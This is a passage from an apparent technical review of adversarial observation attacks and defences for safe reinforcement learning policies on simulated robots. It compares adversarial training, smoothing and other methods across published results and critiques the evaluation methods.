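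*TCRL* says this constraint keeps the reward unpredictable, but the constraint limits only how fast the entropy changes. A policy that earned the same reward at every step would have an entropy of 0 throughout and would satisfy the constraint, even though its reward would be predictable.

### Results

*TCRL* reports costs averaged over 50 episodes and 10 random seeds, with standard deviations. Its settings are close to those of Liu and colleagues, so the cost budget is probably also 5. The table includes two reduced versions of the method, one without the worst-case cost function and one without the reward constraints. The coupled attacker is the mixed one described earlier, which seeks low reward and high cost.

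| Robot and task | Full TCRL, coupled attack | No cost function, coupled attack | No reward constraints, coupled attack | Full TCRL, MC attack | ADV-PPOL(MC), MC attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Circle | 3.84 ± 6.45 | 17.54 ± 10.21 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 15.56 ± 8.01 | 8.58 ± 39.47 |
| Ball, Run | 1.56 ± 1.41 | 27.60 ± 53.44 | 2.73 ± 5.27 | 6.62 ± 7.44 | 4.58 ± 7.77 |
| Car, Circle | 2.38 ± 1.53 | 4.75 ± 15.71 | 2.46 ± 4.25 | 7.58 ± 8.08 | 2.74 ± 3.03 |
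| Car, Run | 0.18 ± 0.26 | 20.52 ± 19.89 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.72 ± 0.24 | 0.44 ± 0.25 |

Under the coupled attack, the full method's average cost was below 5 on every task and lower than that of ADV-PPOL(MC). *TCRL*'s headline figure, a cost reduction of up to 190.77 times, comes from the car on the Run task, where the method's cost was 0.18, compared with 34.52 for a policy trained on random noise.

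The cost function appears to provide most of the safety. Removing it raised the average cost on all four tasks, though the spread on Car-Circle is too wide to support a firm conclusion there. It is unclear whether the reduced version kept an ordinary cost constraint. If it didn't, the comparison shows the benefit of constraining cost at all rather than of estimating the worst case.

The reward constraints did little to improve safety. Without them, the cost was lower on two tasks, slightly higher on Ball-Run and almost unchanged on Car-Circle. But removing them reduced the reward under attack by 51 to 155.

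The MC results are harder to reconcile with the theory. *TCRL* had a higher average cost than ADV-PPOL(MC) on all four tasks, and exceeded 5 on three of them. The spreads are wide enough that most of the individual differences could be due to chance, though all four are in the same direction. *TCRL* attributes the advantage of ADV-PPOL(MC) to training against the MC attack. But a policy whose true worst-case cost is within budget would also be within budget under MC, whatever attack it had trained on. Either the critic underestimated the worst case or the Lagrangian method failed to enforce the constraint. Comparing the critic's estimates with measured costs would help to distinguish these explanations, but *TCRL* doesn't do this.

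MC also caused three to four times as much cost to *TCRL* as the coupled attacker did, so the low costs under the coupled attack may partly reflect a weak attack. The coupled attacker is supposed to reduce reward, and it did so against all four undefended policies. Against *TCRL* it raised reward on all four tasks, for example from 760 to 900 for the car on Run, while adding only 0.18 to the cost. *TCRL* credits its defence for the higher reward, but the attacker could have kept reward lower by leaving the readings unchanged. The attacker is also built from the worst-case cost network, so an error in that network could weaken both the defence and the test.

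## Violations under the attacks used in training

In the *TCRL* experiments, ADV-PPOL(MC), which unlike *TCRL* was trained against the MC attack, had the lower average cost under that attack. A defence should at least work against the attack used in its training. Liu and colleagues tested this on all six combinations of robot and task, and their results are the main evidence that adversarial training can keep safety cost within its budget.

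### The main experiment

As with the undefended policies, every average below covers five training runs with 50 episodes each, and the cost budget is 5. The attack radius was the same in training and testing. Control policies were trained on random noise within that radius.

The table gives average costs, with standard deviations for the adversarially trained policies.

| Robot and task | MC attack: undefended | MC attack: noise-trained | MC attack: ADV-PPOL(MC) | MR attack: undefended | MR attack: noise-trained | MR attack: ADV-PPOL(MR) |
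|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 184.0 | 183.8 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 184.1 | 183.9 | 0.0 ± 0.2 |
| Drone, Run | 79.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 ± 6.5 | 78.8 | 33.3 | 6.6 ± 8.8 |
| Ant, Run | 65.6 | 54.5 | 2.2 ± 1.6 | 120.7 | 81.0 | 1.6 ± 1.4 |
| Car, Circle | 38.6 | 70.9 | 1.4 ± 3.5 | 89.2 | 95.2 | 1.7 ± 2.5 |
| Drone, Circle | 24.1 | 12.9 | 0.9 ± 2.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 2.4 ± 5.2 |
| Ant, Circle | 67.4 | 35.7 | 1.9 ± 5.3 | 80.6 | 54.5 | 3.0 ± 7.9 |

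Compared with no defence, MC training cut the average cost under the MC attack by at least 96% on every task, and all six averages were within the budget. MR training cut the average cost under the MR attack by at least 88%, and only the drone on Run was over the budget, with an average cost of 6.6.

On Run, the MC-trained car almost never sped. Its average cost rounds to 0.0 with a standard deviation of 0.06, which is what a single speeding step in all 250 episodes would produce. It still drove fast, earning a reward of 553 under the MC attack, close to the 561 that the undefended car earned without an attack. The attack seems to have pushed it up to about the speed limit but not past it, much like the car in the speeding example that learned to hold a reading of 0.93.

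On Circle, the MC-trained drone earned more reward under MC than the undefended drone (394 compared with 153), so it probably stayed in the air longer. It still violated the constraint less. Videos on Liu and colleagues' project page show the MC-trained car staying in the safe zone on the same task, with far fewer violations than the undefended car.

The drone's result on Run is weaker than its average suggests. Its cost under MC averaged 3.0 with a standard deviation of 6.5. Because costs can't be negative, this average and standard deviation mean that at least one episode had a cost of about 17 or more in only 100 steps.

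The average is also uncertain. Each method's 250 episodes come from five training runs, and episodes from the same run share a policy, so each method has only five independent results. In another five runs, the MC-trained drone's average could easily be above 5, or the MR-trained drone's below 5.

### Random noise as a control

Noise-trained policies also act on false readings during training, so comparing them with the adversarially trained policies shows how much the choice of false readings matters.

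Noise training lowered the car's safety cost on Run under random noise from 16.7 to 1.0, but its cost under the MC attack was still 183.8. Random errors make the speed reading too high as often as too low, so they largely cancel out and the car needs only a small margin below the speed limit. The MC attacker can lower the reading at every step, so its errors don't cancel out.

Under the MC attack, the noise-trained car earned 4% more reward than the undefended car did without an attack, while the undefended car earned 11% more. Noise training therefore probably removed more than half of the excess speed. The car's safety cost hardly changed, because it was still slightly over the limit on almost every step and a speeding step costs 1 no matter how fast the car is going.

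The drone on Run appears to be an exception. Under MC, the noise-trained drone had an average cost of 0.04, lower than that of the drone trained against MC. This contradicts the claim by Liu and colleagues that their adversarially trained policies were consistently the safest. But the MR attack raised the noise-trained drone's cost to 33.3. A true cost maximizer would have caused at least that much, so the practical MC attacker must have failed badly against this drone. MC also reduced the drone's reward from 343 to 265, which suggests that it was slowing the drone down. A test with MC alone would have made noise training look like the best defence on this task.

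### Leaving out policies that do nothing

Without the rule that excludes policies earning less than 30% of the undefended reward, the three smoothed policies that learned to do almost nothing would have ranked as the safest on their tasks. Every adversarially trained policy met this threshold, though the MC-trained drone on Circle kept only 44% of the undefended reward.

The 30% cut-off is arbitrary and lenient, since a policy that lost two thirds of its reward would still count as a success. It also applies to the average over five training runs, which can hide individual failures. The ant with the MC smoothness penalty passed on the Run task with an average reward of 383, but the standard deviation was 257, so the ant probably learned to walk well in some runs and hardly at all in others.

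### How demanding a matched test is

The attacker runs a new search against the finished policy, so a policy can't pass the test by memorizing a fixed set of false readings. The results therefore show that adversarial training can find policies that perform these tasks and stay within budget under such a search.

The policy might exceed its budget under a stronger attack of the same radius. The search for attacks depends on a critic learned alongside the policy, and the noise-trained drone shows how badly such a search can fail. Adversarial training may even weaken the critic, because a safer policy produces fewer recent violations for it to learn from. The measured cost could then fall without the policy becoming any safer.

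On Run, the attack still clearly made the MC-trained car drive faster, and it raised the MC-trained ant's reward from 615 to 675. The evidence is less clear for the car on Circle, where the attack lowered the reward only from 270 to 264 and raised the cost from 0 to 1.4. The car may have become hard to mislead, or the attacker may have become poor at misleading it. A new attacker trained from scratch against the finished policy would help distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues didn't include one.

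### Other runs and other algorithms

The *TCRL* runs of ADV-PPOL(MC) are a partial replication, since their average cost under the MC attack was below 5 on three of the four tasks. The exception was the ball on Circle, where costs varied so widely that a small share of episodes must have had very high costs.

Liu and colleagues also applied adversarial training to FOCOPS, another constrained algorithm that learns only from fresh episodes. FOCOPS first computes an ideal update that respects the cost constraint, then fits the policy network to it. They tested this combination only on the car. On Run, MC training lowered the cost under MC from 27 to 0.5, and MR training lowered the cost under MR from 25 to 0.5. On Circle, MC training lowered the cost under MC from 31 to 1.0, and MR training lowered the cost under MR from 49 to 0.8.

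Protecting the FOCOPS car was easier than protecting the PPO-Lagrangian car, at least on Run. Undefended, the FOCOPS car had a cost of 27 under MC on that task, versus 184 for PPO-Lagrangian. It also earned less reward without an attack (509 compared with 561), so it was probably driving more slowly and already had a wider margin.

Liu and colleagues also attacked cars trained with two off-policy algorithms, but they didn't apply adversarial training to either algorithm. With one of these, constrained variational policy optimization (CVPO), the car's average cost without an attack was 0.02 on both tasks. Under the MC attack, it rose to 98 on Circle and 23 on Run.

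The other algorithm, SAC-Lagrangian, gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions random. Liu and colleagues tried four sizes of bonus, and the largest produced the highest cost under MC on both tasks, 113 on Circle and 168 on Run. One might have expected training with this bonus to help the policy cope with disturbances.

### A hybrid car's battery

In an early application outside the robot tasks, *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV* (Yan and Sun, 2024) applied the attackers and training methods of Liu and colleagues to a simulated Toyota hybrid car on a standard 10.93 km driving cycle. The policy sets the engine power based on the battery's charge and the car's speed. Its reward is minus the fuel burned, in grams. The cost measures how far the battery's charge strays outside an allowed band, which narrows at the start and end of the trip so that the battery finishes near its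 starting charge.

Draining the battery saves fuel, so the task has an obvious temptation. This may be why the MR attack raised the undefended controller's cost to 10.3, while MC raised it only to 5.3. (Without an attack it was 3.8.)

Yan and Sun trained seven versions of the controller with four seeds each and an attack radius of 0.015. Training against MR lowered the cost under MR from 10.3 to 3.4, while noise training lowered it only to 6.0. The benefit of training against MC is doubtful. It lowered the cost under MC from 5.3 to 3.3, but noise training lowered it further, to 2.5. The MC-trained controller also had a lower cost than the undefended one before any attack (2.7 compared with 3.8), which accounts for about half of its advantage under MC. The standard deviations are large enough that the rest could be chance.

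They conclude that all seven methods except SA-PPOL(MR) solved the problem. This is generous, because the six include the undefended controller and the standard version of SA-PPOL, which had a cost of 30 without any attack, about eight times the undefended controller's.

### RADAR

*Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Amiri, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a method called RADAR. In the abstract, also posted on SSRN, Amiri claims that RADAR leads to "over 80% fewer safety violations" than strong baselines under the strongest attacks.

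RADAR resembles the alternating training of Zhang and colleagues, with a safety constraint added. The attacker is a recurrent network, so its perturbations can depend on earlier ones. Its reward at each step is half the safety cost minus the policy's reward. The attacker updates twice for every policy update, and a Lagrange multiplier rises when the cost under attack exceeds the budget.

The attacker falsifies readings in only one of the two test tasks. In the lane-keeping task, the attacker shifts the steering command instead. In the other task, the policy controls six generators in a simulated power grid and has to keep voltages between 0.94 and 1.06 times their nominal value. The attacker can shift each voltage reading by up to 0.05, about 40% of the width of the safe range.

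The 80% figure comes from the power grid, where RADAR had violations on 5.6% of steps and robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) had them on 28.3%. Amiri calls RARL the strongest baseline, but it trains only to protect reward and has no safety constraint. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of RADAR's attacker from the effect of having a safety constraint.

A better comparison is RSRL, a constrained method in the same study that trains against an attacker without memory. On the power grid, RSRL violated the constraint on 6.9% of steps. RADAR's rate was 19% lower, but the two averages differ by little more than one standard deviation. On lane-keeping, RADAR violated the constraint on 4.2% of steps and RSRL on 5.8%. With 200 steps per episode, these rates give average costs of 8.4 and 11.6, so RADAR was within the budget of 10 and RSRL was slightly over it.

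The abstract's other main result, a 35% higher worst-case reward, is also relative to RARL. It comes from lane-keeping, where RADAR scored 221.7, RSRL 207.8 and RARL 164.2. RADAR's score is only 7% higher than RSRL's, and since RSRL outscored RARL, it is unclear why RARL would count as the strongest baseline.

Amiri trains a new attacker from scratch to test each finished policy, which is stricter than relying on critics from the policy's own training. But the new attacker has the same architecture and objective as the one RADAR trained against, while RSRL trained only against perturbations chosen separately at each step. Some of RADAR's small advantage may come from this difference.

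Amiri also defines the reward in both tasks as the negative of a squared deviation, which can't be above zero, yet all the reported rewards are positive. Either the definition or the numbers must be wrong. The violation rates come from the same experiments, so they may be unreliable too.

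## Violations under attacks not used in training

A policy that withstands the attack used in its training may resist only that way of choosing false readings. To test how far the protection extends, researchers have changed the attacker's objective, then the timing of its perturbations, and finally its method, knowledge and radius together.

### Swapping the two attackers

The smallest change between the training and test attacks is to train a policy against MC and test it against MR, or the reverse. Only the critic that guides the search differs, while the radius and search method stay the same. Liu and colleagues ran this test on all six combinations of robot and task. The table gives average costs, for a budget of 5.

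| Robot and task | MC-trained, MC attack | MC-trained, MR attack | MR-trained, MR attack | MR-trained, MC attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone, Run | 3.0 | 13.5 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Ant, Run | 2.2 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Car, Circle | 1.4 | 9.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Drone, Circle | 0.9 | 11.2 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| Ant, Circle | 1.9 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |

The MC-trained policies stayed within budget on all six tasks under MC but exceeded it on five under MR. The MR-trained policies exceeded the budget on only two tasks under MC. Averaged over the six tasks, switching from the training attack to the other one raised the cost of the MC-trained policies from 1.6 to 8.0 and that of the MR-trained policies from 2.6 to 3.2.

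Both defences still greatly reduced safety cost under the attack they were not trained on, but often not by enough to satisfy the constraint. Under MR, the MC-trained policies incurred over 80% less cost than the undefended policies on five tasks, and 44% less for the drone on Circle. Under MC, the MR-trained policies incurred over 90% less on five tasks, and 72% less for the drone on Circle.

The increases under MR show how much the guarantee for MC training weakens when the attacker only approximately maximizes cost. The MC-trained drone on Run had a cost of 3.0 under the practical MC attacker and 13.5 under MR, so the practical attacker caused less than a quarter of the possible cost.

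Policies trained against MR were safer under the attack not used in their training, even though MR training has the weaker theoretical guarantee. There are probably two reasons for this. MR was the more damaging attacker against several of the undefended policies, so a policy trained against it had to learn a wider margin. The reward critic also gets more training signal, because the robot earns reward at nearly every step but violates the constraint only occasionally.

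Some of the averages come from very uneven results. The MC-trained drone on Circle had an average cost of 11.2 under MR with a standard deviation of 22.1, about what would result if a fifth of the episodes had a cost of 56 and the rest had none. If those episodes all came from one of the five training runs, only that run's policy would be dangerous.

The base algorithm also affects the result. Liu and colleagues repeated the swap with FOCOPS on the car, and every average cost stayed within budget. The MC-trained FOCOPS car had a cost of 0.6 under MR on both tasks, whereas the MC-trained PPO-Lagrangian car had a cost of 9.0 on Circle. The MR-trained FOCOPS car had a cost of 1.6 under MC on Circle and 0.6 on Run.

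Mixed attackers, which combine the reward and cost critics, caused almost no safety cost in the adversarially trained cars. The MC-trained car on Circle had a cost of 0.8 when the attacker put a quarter of the weight on cost and the rest on reward, and 9.0 when it put all the weight on reward. An ideal attacker should cause at least as much cost when it gives cost some weight, so the cost critic probably steered the search away from the most harmful readings.

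### Random noise, MAD and AMAD

Neither defence used random noise, MAD or AMAD in training. The average cost of the adversarially trained policies never exceeded 1.4 under random noise, or 4.3 under AMAD, which perturbs only the states with the highest estimated cost. AMAD is a fairly easy test, since it pushed the undefended policies over the budget on only three of the six tasks. An attacker that minimizes reward was an even easier test, causing costs of at most 1.4 on the four tasks where Liu and colleagues report it.

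MAD was more damaging to the drone. On Circle, it raised the cost of the MC-trained drone to 7.6 and that of the MR-trained drone to 12.3. The second figure is the highest average cost that any of the five attackers caused for an MR-trained policy, even though MAD uses no information about safety. Testing only with MC and MR would not have revealed this weakness. MAD was also the most damaging attacker against the undefended drone on this task.

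Someone who wants a policy to stay within budget under all five attackers should look at the highest of the five costs:

| Robot and task | MC-trained: highest cost | Attack | MR-trained: highest cost | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 0.0 | MR | 0.0 | MR |
| Drone, Run | 13.5 | MR | 6.6 | MR |
| Ant, Run | 5.3 | MR | 1.6 | MR |
| Car, Circle | 9.0 | MR | 2.2 | MC |
| Drone, Circle | 11.2 | MR | 12.3 | MAD |
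| Ant, Circle | 9.0 | MR | 5.7 | MC |

By this standard, MC training succeeded on one task and MR training on three.

Liu and colleagues instead report the average cost over the attackers, which is below 5 for every adversarially trained policy, and conclude that these policies are robust against all five attacks. But an attacker who can choose among the methods needs only one that works. Their averages also appear to include the episodes without an attack. For the MC-trained drone on Circle, the mean over the five attacks is 4.8, but they report 4.0, which is the mean when the unattacked cost of zero is included as a sixth value.

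Training on the wrong disturbance can make a policy less safe under a new attack than an undefended one. Under MAD on Circle, the undefended car had a cost of only 4.9, while the noise-trained car had a cost of 103.5. The noise-trained car also earned nearly twice as much reward, 337 compared with 181. It had probably learned to keep following the circle despite the disturbance, so it kept reaching the parts outside the safe zone, which the undefended car seldom did under MAD. Similarly, under AMAD on Run, the drone had a cost of 31.4 with noise training and 1.8 without it.

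### Attacks that build up over time

The coupled attacker in *TCRL* limits how much the perturbation can change between steps, which none of the training attacks did. *TCRL*'s runs of ADV-PPOL(MC) therefore show how well MC training works against an attack with this limit. The table gives average costs.

| Robot and task | Undefended, coupled attack | Noise-trained, coupled attack | ADV-PPOL(MC), coupled attack | ADV-PPOL(MC), MC attack |
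|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Circle | 75.4 | 72.8 | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Ball, Run | 241.5 | 140.4 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Car, Circle | 2.7 | 38.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Car, Run | 30.8 | 34.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

MC training cut the ball's cost under the coupled attack by 66% on Circle and 88% on Run, but the remaining cost was still five or six times a budget of 5. Under the same attack, MC training removed almost all of the car's cost on Run. The car's result on Circle is weak evidence about the defence, because the coupled attack hardly harmed the undefended car. With no attack, the MC-trained car had a cost of 3.7 on this task, which is higher than its cost under the coupled attack.

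*TCRL* attributes the high costs to temporal coupling, which MC training does not address. That explanation can't be complete, because every coupled attack is also an ordinary attack within the same radius. A true cost maximizer would therefore have produced a cost of at least 29.3 for the MC-trained ball on Run, whereas the MC attacker produced only 4.6. The test found harmful observations that the MC search had missed.

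The coupled attacker differs from MC in other ways that could explain why it found the violations. It seeks low reward as well as high cost, and it searches over the actions that false readings could cause, using a critic trained to estimate worst-case cost. MC caused a cost of only 10.6 on the undefended ball on Run, so it was already a poor measure of vulnerability on that task. Running the MC attacker on the same policies with and without the limit on changes would isolate the effect of timing.

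### An attacker with only recorded episodes

In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan and colleagues test an attack much further from the training conditions. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and can practise in its own copy of the task. It has no access to the policy's weights, gradients or critics, and it can't try out readings on the policy before the attack. It makes 25 search steps at every time step, each 5% of the radius.

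They attacked checkpoints (saved policies) that Liu and colleagues had released. The table gives average costs at a radius of 0.10.

| Checkpoint | Car, Circle | Drone, Run |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 65.6 |
| Adversarially trained | 65–67 | 108–210 |
| SA-PPOL with the MC penalty | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training reduced the car's cost by about a third, but the adversarially trained drones had more cost than the undefended one. Smoothing with the MC penalty almost eliminated violations in both cases. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* concludes that smoothness regularization reduces the cost of the attack, while adversarial training protects inconsistently. (Fan and colleagues also tried contaminating the recorded episodes to mislead the attacker, and this gave inconsistent protection too.)

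The large radius is the main reason for caution. The car trained at a radius of 0.05 and the drone at 0.025, so the attacker could shift their readings by two and four times as much, respectively, as in training. The speeding example shows why this could defeat adversarial training in particular. A car that has learned to hold a reading of 0.93 drives at 0.98 when the attacker subtracts 0.05, just within the limit of 1.00. If the attacker subtracts 0.10, the car drives at 1.03, while an undefended car that holds a reading of 0.98 drives at 1.08. Both cars would then speed at every step, and because each speeding step adds a safety cost of 1 regardless of speed, the defence would no longer reduce the total.

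*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* gives no costs for the defended checkpoints at the training radius, so it doesn't show whether the protection had already failed there. Its test at a larger radius is still relevant to a deployed robot, whose sensor errors may exceed the radius its designer chose. But the test doesn't refute a claim of protection only up to 0.05 or 0.025.

The drone comparison also has a weak baseline. Random noise at the same radius gave the undefended drone a cost of 128.8, about twice the 65.6 from the demonstration attack, so that attack was far from the worst case for that drone. The range for the adversarially trained drones, 108 to 210, includes 128.8, so it does not clearly show that the defence made matters worse.

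These costs also cannot be compared with the earlier ones for the drone on Run, because the episodes differ in length. Liu and colleagues used episodes of 100 steps, in which a policy that broke both the speed limit and the boundary at every step would have a cost of 200, so a cost of 210 is impossible. The recorded episodes in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* average 300 steps, so its drone had about three times as long to accumulate cost.

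Finally, each configuration has only one checkpoint, which says little about what the training method usually produces.

### Why smoothing failed in one study and did best in the other

In the original experiments, the car trained using SA-PPOL with the MC penalty had a cost of 91 on Circle under the MC attack. On the same task, the checkpoint in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* had a cost of 0.8 at twice the radius. Liu and colleagues' results for their other attackers help reconcile these numbers. The costs below are for SA-PPOL with the MC penalty, at the training radius.

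| Robot and task | Random | MAD | AMAD | MC | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Circle | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 91.1 | 87.6 |
| Drone, Run | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 23.0 | 21.5 |

In 2023, these policies were already safe under every attack except MC and MR, which use the policy's critics to choose the false reading. AMAD also uses a cost critic, but only to decide which states to attack. MAD computes gradients through the policy's weights, as MC and MR do, but caused no violations. Access to the weights was therefore not enough, and the attacker also needed to know which changes of action would raise the policy's expected cost or reward in a given state.

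The demonstration attacker learns to score how unsafe a state looks and to model how actions change the state, and it uses both to choose a harmful action. It can't compute which false reading would make the victim take that action, so it computes one that would make its own stand-in policy take it. The stand-in learns from about 12,000 steps, compared with 4 million for the victim on Circle. The false readings harm the victim only if it responds to them in roughly the same way as the stand-in.

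The undefended car evidently responded in a similar way, since its cost reached 96.8. The smoothness penalty changes this response by training the policy to treat a false reading like the true one, so a reading that makes the stand-in turn outward may have little effect on the smoothed car. The MC attacker doesn't have this problem because it searches the smoothed car's own network for any remaining sensitivity and repeats the search at every step.

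Adversarial training has no such penalty, so the policy may still react sharply to false readings and rely on a margin to absorb the consequences. This would explain why it withstood MC at the training radius but did poorly at two or four times that radius, even against an attacker that knew much less. The explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it by varying the attacker's knowledge and the radius separately.

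The low costs in the newer study don't show that smoothing makes a policy safe at a radius of 0.10. Every reading allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.10, so the strongest attack at the larger radius is at least as harmful. If the checkpoint resembles the cars that Liu and colleagues tested, some sequence of readings within 0.10 would raise its cost to about 91 or more.

The drone's cost may also be 0.0 because the drone barely moves and so doesn't exceed the speed limit. In the original experiments, MAD cut the reward of the drone with the MC penalty from 223 to 65 at a quarter of the radius used in the newer study. The newer study also has no ant tasks, so it doesn't retest the ant on Circle, which learned nothing when trained with this penalty.

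### When a crash lowers the total cost

An attack that makes a drone crash can lower the total cost while violations per step rise, because the episode has fewer steps.

This could easily happen with the undefended drone on Circle. It had 0.09 violations per step under the weakest demonstration attack, which gives a total cost of 27 over a full episode of 300 steps. It had 0.26 per step under the strongest, so any episode that ended before step 104 would have a total cost below 27, and a table of total costs would make the stronger attack look weaker.

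This affects comparisons between defences as well as between attacks. Under the MR attack on Circle, the undefended drone had a cost of 20.0 and the MC-trained drone had a cost of 11.2, a reduction of 44%. The MC-trained drone also earned about twice as much reward, so it probably flew for longer and had a reduction in violations per step of more than 44%. Early crashes may also help explain why, on Run, a targeted attack caused the undefended drone only half as much cost as random noise. If the adversarially trained drones stayed in the air longer under the same attack, they had more time to accumulate their costs of 108 to 210.

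Violations per step can also be misleading. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* divides total violations by total steps, which gives long episodes more weight. Suppose one episode lasts 300 steps without a violation, and another has violations on 10 of its 20 steps before the drone crashes. The combined rate is 10/320, or about 3%, although half the episodes ended in a crash. Readers therefore also need the share of episodes that end early, which Fan and colleagues report as well.

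An evaluator could instead count every step after a crash as a violation. The second episode would then have a cost of 10 + 280 = 290, and an attack could not look weaker just because it destroyed the robot sooner. But this cost differs from the one the policy learned to keep under budget, so the evaluator would have to report it separately.

### A flat critic can make a dangerous policy look safe

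The MC attack was weak on Fan and colleagues' physical robot. The cost critic was nearly flat, so the attack mainly reduced the throttle, and slowing a robot down seldom makes it less safe.

Even a tiny gradient has a direction, which may come from an error in the critic. Suppose the real danger comes from steering towards an obstacle, but the critic predicts a future cost of 0.500 for every steering angle. Because of a small fitting error, it predicts 0.502 when the throttle is slightly lower. The gradient then points towards reducing the throttle, and the search does not target the steering. If the size of each search step depends on the size of the gradient, the reading will barely change. If the steps have a fixed size, the attacker will use its whole radius to slow the robot down.

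In both cases the measured cost stays low, and someone looking only at that number would credit the policy.

Before trusting the attack, an evaluator can check for a flat critic by putting the robot in the same state many times, forcing it to take a range of actions, and comparing the resulting costs with the critic's predictions. If hard steering leads to a collision in the simulator but the critic assigns it the same cost as driving straight, the MC result cannot be used to judge the policy.

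### What an adaptive test would require

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works, and its designer keeps improving it against the finished policy until the cost stops rising. For a constrained policy, such a test would need at least the following:

1. The evaluator freezes the policy and gives the attacker its weights.
2. The attacker trains a new cost critic on episodes in which the attacks continue. These episodes have to include plenty of violations, if necessary from deliberately reckless driving.
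3. The gradient search starts from several random points within the radius as well as from the true reading, because a search from one point can get stuck.
4. A separate attacker learns by reinforcement learning, with the victim's cost as its reward, so that it can plan many steps ahead.
5. The evaluator reports the highest cost that any attacker caused for each training run, along with violations per step and early endings.

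The attacks should also target the way each defence works. Against adversarial training with MC, the obvious choice is an attacker that takes a harmless-looking first step to reach a state where later attacks do more damage, since the training attacker misses such plans. A smoothed policy should be tested with small errors in a consistent direction over a long period, because its reactions are weak but can accumulate. For *TCRL*, the attacker needs its own critic, so that an error in the defence's worst-case estimate doesn't also weaken the test.

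An evaluator can detect some failures of an attacker without knowing the true maximum cost. A cost-maximizing attacker should cause at least as much cost as any other attacker at the same radius, and that cost should never fall as the radius grows. The MC attacker of Liu and colleagues fails the first check on all six policies trained against it, since MR caused more cost each time, though only by 0.02 for the car on Run. Passing both checks wouldn't prove that an attacker is strong, but failing either one shows that the reported cost is below the true maximum.

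Choosing the strongest of many attackers introduces an error in the opposite direction. Each attacker's average safety cost comes from a limited number of episodes, and the highest average is likely to be partly luck. The evaluator should therefore use one set of episodes to choose the attacker and a new set to measure the safety cost it causes.

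## Conservatism and lost reward

A defended policy usually earns less reward than an undefended one when nobody attacks. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, all twelve adversarially trained policies (two for each combination of robot and task) earned less, by 10% to 56%.

### Where the loss comes from

Adversarial training enforces the cost budget on attacked behaviour. In the earlier example with a speed limit of 1.50 and an ε of 0.05, the undefended car holds a speed reading of 1.49. If an attacker lowers every reading by 0.05, the car has to hold a reading of 1.45 to keep its true speed at 1.50. When nobody attacks, the same car drives at 1.45, which is about 2.7% slower than 1.49 and loses about 2.7% of the reward on a task where reward is proportional to distance. The car can't slow down only when it is under attack, because a reading of 1.45 looks the same in both cases.

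The real car trained against MC lost more than this on Run: its unattacked reward was 505.8, 10% below the undefended car's 560.9. The real attacker can shift all the readings at once, and it raised the undefended car's reward by 11%. If speed rose by the same proportion, a car would have to drive at about 1.35 when unattacked to end up at 1.50 under attack. That speed is about 10% below 1.49, which matches the measured loss.

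The margin also explains why defended policies on Run earn more reward when attacked. The MC attack raised the defended car's reward from 505.8 to 553.0 by using up the margin without exceeding it.

Unattacked cost doesn't show how large a margin is, because a car at 1.45 and a car at 1.49 both have a cost of zero. Nine of the twelve adversarially trained policies had an unattacked cost of zero, and the other three had at most 1.2, against a budget of 5.

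The training objective may add to the lost reward because it includes only the reward earned under attack. Suppose two policies meet the cost budget under attack. The first earns 553 with attacks and 506 without, and the second earns 550 with attacks and 540 without. Adversarial training would select the first, even if attacks are rare. A designer who expects few attacks could instead maximize reward without attacks while still constraining cost under attack, although this would require collecting episodes with and without attacks.

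### Unattacked reward of each defence

The table gives each defended policy's unattacked reward as a share of the undefended policy's, calculated from the averages that Liu and colleagues report.

| Robot and task | ADV-PPOL(MC) | ADV-PPOL(MR) | SA-PPOL, MAD penalty | SA-PPOL, MC penalty | SA-PPOL, MR penalty | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 90% | 89% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
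| Ant, Run | 88% | 85% | 100% | 55% | 16% | 99% |
| Drone, Run | 76% | 65% | 98% | 64% | 0% | 99% |
| Ant, Circle | 65% | 66% | 106% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Car, Circle | 60% | 61% | 98% | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Drone, Circle | 44% | 51% | 85% | 68% | 48% | 103% |

Liu and colleagues write that their adversarially trained policies have the lowest costs "while maintaining high rewards in most tasks". That fairly describes the results for the car and the ant on Run. On all three Circle tasks, however, MC training reduced the reward by at least a third, and by more than half for the drone.

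MR and MC training both kept about 70% of the undefended reward on average. MR training also protected better against the attack left out of its training, so it looks like the better choice, except perhaps for the drone on Run.

The standard smoothness penalty preserved nearly all the reward on most tasks, but those policies were usually unsafe under the MC and MR attacks. On Run, however, the car with the MC penalty met the budget under both attacks and kept 98% of the undefended reward. Under the MC attack it earned 568, more than the 553 earned by the car trained against that attack. Both cars met the budget, so the smoothed car did better by the standard of adversarial training itself. The adversarially trained car had fewer violations, but its 10% loss of reward on this task was more than was needed to stay within budget under these attacks.

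The base algorithm also affects how much reward the policy loses. With FOCOPS, the car trained against MC kept 93% of the undefended reward on Run and 88% on Circle. The car trained against MR kept 96% on Run and lost nothing on Circle, where it earned 306 and the undefended car earned 304.

*TCRL* reports smaller losses on its own four tasks:

| Robot and task | ADV-PPOL(MC) | TCRL |
|---|---|---|
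| Ball, Circle | 69% | 83% |
| Ball, Run | 89% | 91% |
| Car, Circle | 88% | 92% |
| Car, Run | 94% | 93% |

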